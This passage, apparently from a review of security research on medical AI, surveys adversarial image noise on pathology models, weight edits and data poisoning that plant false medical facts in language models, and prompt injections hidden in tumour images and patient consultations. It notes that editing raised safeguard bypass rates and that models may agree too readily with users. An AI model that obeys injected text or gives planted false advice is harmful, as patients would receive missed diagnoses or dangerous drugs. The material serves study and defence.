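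It is unclear how visible the pattern is, because the paper calls it visually imperceptible but also reports that it caused "clear visual perturbations" in the tumour images. The effect on whole slides was smaller. A pattern computed on the image encoder of SlideChat, a system that answers questions about slides, lowered the system's average accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%. Its accuracy on oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell more, from 79.3% to 60.6%.

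Blurring the images removed most of the attack's effect but also removed detail that pathologists need, and a new pattern computed to account for the blur evaded this defence. Adding trained "robustness tokens" to the model's input raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%. A separate network trained to detect the patterns recognised 99.8% of attacked images while wrongly flagging about 0.5% of clean ones. The paper also recommends that a pathologist review the result, since the noise doesn't prevent a person from reading the slide.

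Liu and colleagues had full access to CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, three models that condense a whole slide into one set of features. They picked one patch at random, about 0.1% of the slide's patches, and altered it to shift the slide's features as far as possible. In the 2022 pipeline, which averaged 100 tile scores between 0 and 1, a single tile could move the average by at most 0.01. The newer models combine patches in more complex ways, so one patch can have a much larger effect.

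Some of the accuracy losses in the paper's results are far larger than the 20% maximum given in its abstract. PRISM's accuracy at distinguishing twelve groups of brain tumours fell from 89.9% to 28.3%. For the three kidney cancer subtypes, the worst attacks lowered PRISM's accuracy from 90.0% to 44.4% and TITAN's from 94.5% to 79.1%, but CHIEF's only from 96.4% to 92.8%. Differences this large suggest that "use a ViT" is too coarse a rule for choosing a robust foundation model. Larger models were easier to attack in these experiments, but three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

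Oddly, the single-step FGSM often did more damage than the multi-step attacks, possibly because the attacks maximised the shift in the features, and the largest shift need not cause the most errors. A better-aimed attack might therefore do more harm. Adding random noise of at most one grey level to every patch noticeably weakened the attack. Liu's team presents this as a preliminary defence, but Wang's experience with blurring is a reason for caution, because an attacker who expects the noise can try to compensate for it.

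Adversarial training has a stronger record, but the best evidence here comes from CNNs. Malik and colleagues used the fact that patches from the same slide or patient share a diagnosis. During training, the attack pushes a patch's features away from those of other patches from the same slide and patient, and the model learns to bring them back together. Under PGD at 8/255, their ResNet-50 classified 57.2% of brain tumour patches correctly, compared with 5.5% for the undefended version. For whole slides, the figures were 75.1% and 3.1%.

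The training sharply reduced accuracy on clean slides as well as clean patches, with slide accuracy falling from 89.1% to 76.3%. The test attacks targeted the features rather than the final classification, so the model may be somewhat less robust than these figures suggest. Even so, a CNN withstood attacks about 20 times as strong as the "high" setting of 2022. The study included no ViTs, so it does not show whether the same training would have helped them more.

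### Accidental differences between hospitals

A model that resists attacks can still fail on slides from another hospital because of differences in staining and scanners, which affect every slide. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced the PathoROB benchmark for this problem in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). PathoROB's robustness index measures how far a model's features reflect biology rather than the hospital of origin. All 20 foundation models they tested had deficits, some serious enough to cause diagnostic errors. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites an earlier version of the study, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for models with more training data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the index for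 every tested model, by 0.048 to 0.366.

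## From altered images to attacks on medical language models

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues supported their warning about models that combine text and images by citing a 2021 blog post by Stanislav Fort. Fort had attacked CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, by altering pixels and by placing pieces of text in the picture. From 2023 on, members of the group tested attacks on medical language models, beginning with attacks on the facts a model has stored.

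### False facts in a model's weights

Hospitals have a good reason to run language models on their own computers, because they then don't have to send patient data to a company. They can download an open model from a public repository, but someone may have tampered with it there. *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023) showed how precise such tampering can be. *npj Digital Medicine* published an extended version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, in 2024.

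The attack exploits a part of the transformer that works roughly like a lookup table. In each layer, a small network turns the text so far, for example half a sentence about insulin, into a vector k, the key. It then multiplies the key by a matrix of weights W:

v = Wk

The value v carries what the model associates with insulin. Han's team searched for another value, v′, that makes the model finish the sentence with a false statement. They then replaced W with a matrix W′ for which W′k = v′, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. The search for v′ follows gradients, as PGD does, but this attack permanently changes the model, whereas an image attack changes one input.

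The edited matrix holds 1.1% of the model's weights, or about 66 million numbers in GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that the team used in the preprint. Before the edits, GPT-J gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one for 2.4% of 1,038 biomedical facts. Afterwards it did so for 99.7%, and for 95.0% when the team reworded the question. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, stayed at 7.82.

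For the 2024 version, the team used GPT-4o to generate a new set of 1,025 facts and added three models: Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a medical model built on Llama-2. In one example, the edited model doubled the maximum daily dose of paracetamol from 4 grams to 8, an amount that can damage the liver. The team also wrote false statements to match questions from the US medical licensing exam. Llama-3 then changed 36.0% of its answers, though not always to wrong ones. The same technique raised the share of requests that got past Llama-3's safeguards from 2% to 58% on a standard set of harmful requests.

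Unchanged perplexity means the edits did no general damage. But perplexity is an average over a lot of text, so a single false fact would barely change it, and a hospital that relied on it would miss the tampering. The team also reported that planted facts persisted to the end of a conversation, which is unsurprising because a model's weights do not change during use. A harder test would be whether a planted fact survives fine-tuning on a hospital's own data. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

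As a defence, they propose computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model's weights and comparing it with the official version's hash. They cite Finlayson's article, which had suggested fingerprints for medical images. A hash can verify an exact copy, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes it. They therefore recommend keeping a permanent record of every update and requiring each new version to pass medical tests. They did not test these measures on a large scale.

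Independent studies reached similar results by corrupting the training data instead. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, reported that corrupting as little as 0.001% of a model's training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on deliberately harmful answers to questions about real patient notes. GPT-4o then recommended vaccination in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% after fine-tuning on clean answers. On three sets of medical exam and research questions, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored within four percentage points of the clean ones in eight of nine comparisons. Poisoned fine-tuning left unusually large weights in Llama-3.3, which might help investigators detect the attack.

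### Hidden instructions in cancer images

Unlike editing a model's weights, prompt injection does not require access to the model file. The attacker places text in the model's input that the model treats as an instruction, against the user's intention. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to analyse through the same channel.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested these attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They used 18 images with a clearly visible malignant tumour, three of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images and stained tissue. The models had to describe each image in a fixed format. The injected text told them to report a healthy organ. It appeared in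 the user's message, in the image or in another image shown just before. Text in images was easy to read, very small or almost the same shade as its background.

The team queried four models between June and September 2024, three times for each combination, and counted 594 attacks. A doctor judged whether each answer missed the tumour. The last column of the table gives the share of otherwise detected tumours that the attack concealed. This calculation assumes that an injection never helped a model find a tumour.

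| Model | Missed without attack | Missed with attack | Detected tumours concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column suggests that GPT-4o and Reka Core were about equally vulnerable. GPT-4o has a higher attack success rate (67 points, compared with 51 for Reka Core) because Clusmann and colleagues define that rate as the difference between the two miss rates, and Reka Core had fewer correct answers that the attack could turn into misses.

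The exact percentages may be unreliable. The sample sizes given with the miss rates under attack add up to 509, not 594. For three of the four models, these miss rates are also identical to those in the team's 2024 preprint, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, which covered only nine liver images. The match may be a coincidence or a mistake in updating the figures, but the overall effect is large enough that the conclusion holds either way.

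Almost invisible text worked about as well as legible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of tumours with low-contrast text, fewer than without an attack, so it probably could not read the instruction. The authors call such text non-obvious to people but do not report testing this with observers. The text differed from its background by more than ten grey levels, so it would survive being saved as an ordinary image file, unlike the noise in the main experiments of 2022.

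The team then tried three defences. The first was a reminder to act ethically. In the second, another copy of the model saw the first answer, searched the image for malicious content, and then either repeated that answer or gave its own. The third combined the two. None of them helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%. The authors attribute this to better alignment training, but they had no access to the training and could not test this explanation.

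All 18 images showed cancer, so the study did not test injections that make a model report a tumour where there is none. Three images per type are also too few to rank the types reliably. The attack raised the miss rate by 61 percentage points for tissue and by 32 for ultrasound, but the only significant difference was between CT and ultrasound.

### Pen marks on tissue slides

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for instance to note a tumour's stage or the number of affected lymph nodes. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues asked whether such notes could mislead a model without an attacker. They posted the study in December 2024, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2025.

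The team digitally added the writing to real slides to compare the same tissue with a correct label, a wrong label and no label. In October and November 2024, it asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to determine the stage of colorectal tumours, count affected lymph nodes and identify mutations in thyroid cancer. Without labels, their average accuracy on these tasks was 52%, 31% and 64%, respectively. With wrong labels, all three models scored 0%. With correct labels, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

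A second experiment used less direct hints. The team put the logo of an invented prostate or ovarian cancer centre in the corner of each slide and asked where the tumour came from. Without a logo, accuracy ranged from 18% to 43%. A logo naming the wrong organ lowered it to between 0% and 9%, and one naming the right organ raised it to at least 90%. The team then repeated all the tests with an instruction to consider only the tissue, bringing the total to 3,888 observations. The instruction made no significant difference to accuracy with misleading labels. The models also did not reliably flag conflicts between the label and the tissue when asked to.

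To find out how common such writing is, the team inspected 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which was used to train the 2022 classifiers, and found pen marks on an average of 11.6%. In five German pathology institutes, the average was 18.1%, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text. Much of that text would be harmless, such as a case number, and real notes about the diagnosis are usually correct.

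The models' errors are less irrational than a score of 0% suggests, because the models were given a reduced image of the slide, from which they often could not make the diagnosis, and a label that would usually be reliable in practice. Calling the label a prompt injection, as Clusmann and colleagues do, is also a stretch, because it gives false information but no instruction. A more common danger may be that correct notes make a model look better than it is, since a developer who tests it on marked slides could think it is diagnosing the tissue when it is only reading the notes. Clusmann and colleagues suggest masking labels or removing the background before the slide is given to the model, though they did not test this.

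### Access, visibility and architecture

The attacks differ in ways that matter for defence:

| Attack | Access needed | What changes | Visible to a person? | Could another architecture help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | The image, plus the model's parameters or repeated queries | Pixel values | Not at the low strengths of 2022 | Partly, against weak attacks, though training matters too |
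| Weight editing | The model file before the hospital installs it | One matrix of weights | No, but comparison with the original file reveals it | No evidence; all four tested models were transformers |
| Prompt injection | Any text or image that reaches the model | The model's input | Sometimes; small or faint text is easy to miss | No evidence; models differ, but for unknown reasons |
| Misleading pen mark | None, since no attacker is involved | Writing on the slide | Yes | Untested; masking the writing is a more direct remedy |

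In 2022 the group advised replacing CNNs with ViTs, but there is no equivalent replacement for medical language models, because the ones Han's team edited already use self-attention. A vision-language model is useful partly because it can relate written words to the rest of an image, and prompt injection exploits this same ability.

How realistic an attack is depends largely on the access it requires. Clusmann's team mentions a malicious browser extension that changes a doctor's request before it reaches the model, but an attacker who controls the browser could just as well change the answer on the screen. An image from an outside clinic is a more distinctive risk, because the hidden text is already in the file and the attacker doesn't need access to the hospital's systems.

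### The link to the 2022 study

Tianyu Han, Daniel Truhn and Kather, who were among the 2022 paper's authors, devised the weight-editing study together, according to its statement of contributions. The study does not cite the 2022 paper. For its gradient search, it cites Mądry's work and Han's 2021 paper on adversarial training, so its clearest technical link is to the earlier X-ray research.

Jan Clusmann, who was not an author of the 2022 study, designed the prompt injection experiments, and Kather supervised them. The paper cites the 2022 study once, alongside another reference, for the point that new technologies bring new vulnerabilities. The pen-mark preprint cites both of Han's papers and the first prompt injection study, but not the 2022 study. The later work thus continues a research interest of the same people. There is no evidence that the 2022 experiments prompted it, even though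 their authors had anticipated such attacks.

### Newer models and independent tests

Developers have since replaced all the models that Clusmann's team tested in 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which Clusmann and Kather co-authored, reports the largest improvement in a later test. The team showed four models 100 short videos of operations and endoscopies and asked, for example, whether there was bleeding or a visible polyp. False text in the prompt lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 26%, and that of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. Accuracy fell from 65% to 21% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and from 70% to 21% for the open model Qwen 2.5-VL.

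False text displayed throughout the video had a similar effect. In a smaller test, it made models both overlook real bleeding and report bleeding that was not there. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen but made o4-mini-high worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the written reasoning that the injections disrupt perception and do not merely override the final answer. This is uncertain, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The pen-mark study warned that a model may present an answer taken from a label as if it came from the tissue.

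Yang and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health and the University of Maryland found no such progress between model generations. When they replaced the normal prompt with a malicious one, GPT-4 recommended vaccination in 4.0% of cases instead of 100%, and the newer GPT-4o in 6.5% instead of 88.1%. Under attack, GPT-4o suggested dangerous drug combinations less often than GPT-4 (61% versus 81%) but suggested unnecessary scans at least as often. Llama-3.3 was easier to attack than the older Llama-2 models.

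*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a South Korean study, reports the highest success rates. The team simulated consultations between patients and three small commercial models, using twelve scenarios that ranged from unsuitable ginseng recommendations to drugs that harm an unborn child. Each scenario was run three times per model with an injection and three times without. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation, while others supplied invented research or guidelines. The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 consultations, compared with 4 unsafe recommendations in 108 consultations without an attack. They succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 consultations with Claude 3 Haiku. In 75 of the 108 attacked consultations, the unsafe advice persisted when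 the patient asked a follow-up question.

In October 2025, the same team tested three leading models on one scenario, a pregnant woman with nausea. The injection was meant to make them recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None recommended it without the injection. Five successes in five attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and the team used a more refined attack than in the main experiment, so these results cannot be used to rank the models or measure progress. They do show that the best models of late 2025 were still vulnerable. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026.

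### The 2026 review

In 2026, Clusmann, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn, Kather and eleven co-authors published a review in *Nature*, *Safety and security of large language models in healthcare*. Deutsches Ärzteblatt, the journal of the German medical profession, reported on it in August. The review follows a language model from its design and training data to its use in the clinic. According to a summary by the group's research centre, EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine*, it distinguishes three sources of risk:

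- Security risks come from attackers and include poisoned training data, interference with the model and prompt injection, as well as weak IT systems that expose patient data.
- Safety risks come from the model itself, which may invent facts or agree too readily with the user.
- Interaction risks arise when doctors trust a confident answer too much or accept it because it confirms what they already believed.

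The review recommends secure development, careful selection of training data, and testing that continues after a model enters clinical use. Each hospital should have a team responsible for its AI systems. Central security operations centres should collect incident reports from many hospitals and coordinate the response. This would be particularly useful when many hospitals have downloaded the same manipulated model, since a single false answer at one hospital might look like an ordinary error. The review also calls for regulation that can keep up with software that changes after approval. Some staff already use language models without their hospital's knowledge, and most of these measures would not cover that use.

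Human oversight remains essential, according to the authors. A doctor who looked at the 18 cancer images would probably have caught the attacks, because the tumours were visible. Oversight offers less protection when a doctor reads only the model's summary, or when the model predicts something that nobody can see in the image. The review's warning about overconfidence in AI applies here too, so a hospital would have to test whether its doctors notice the errors they are supposed to catch.
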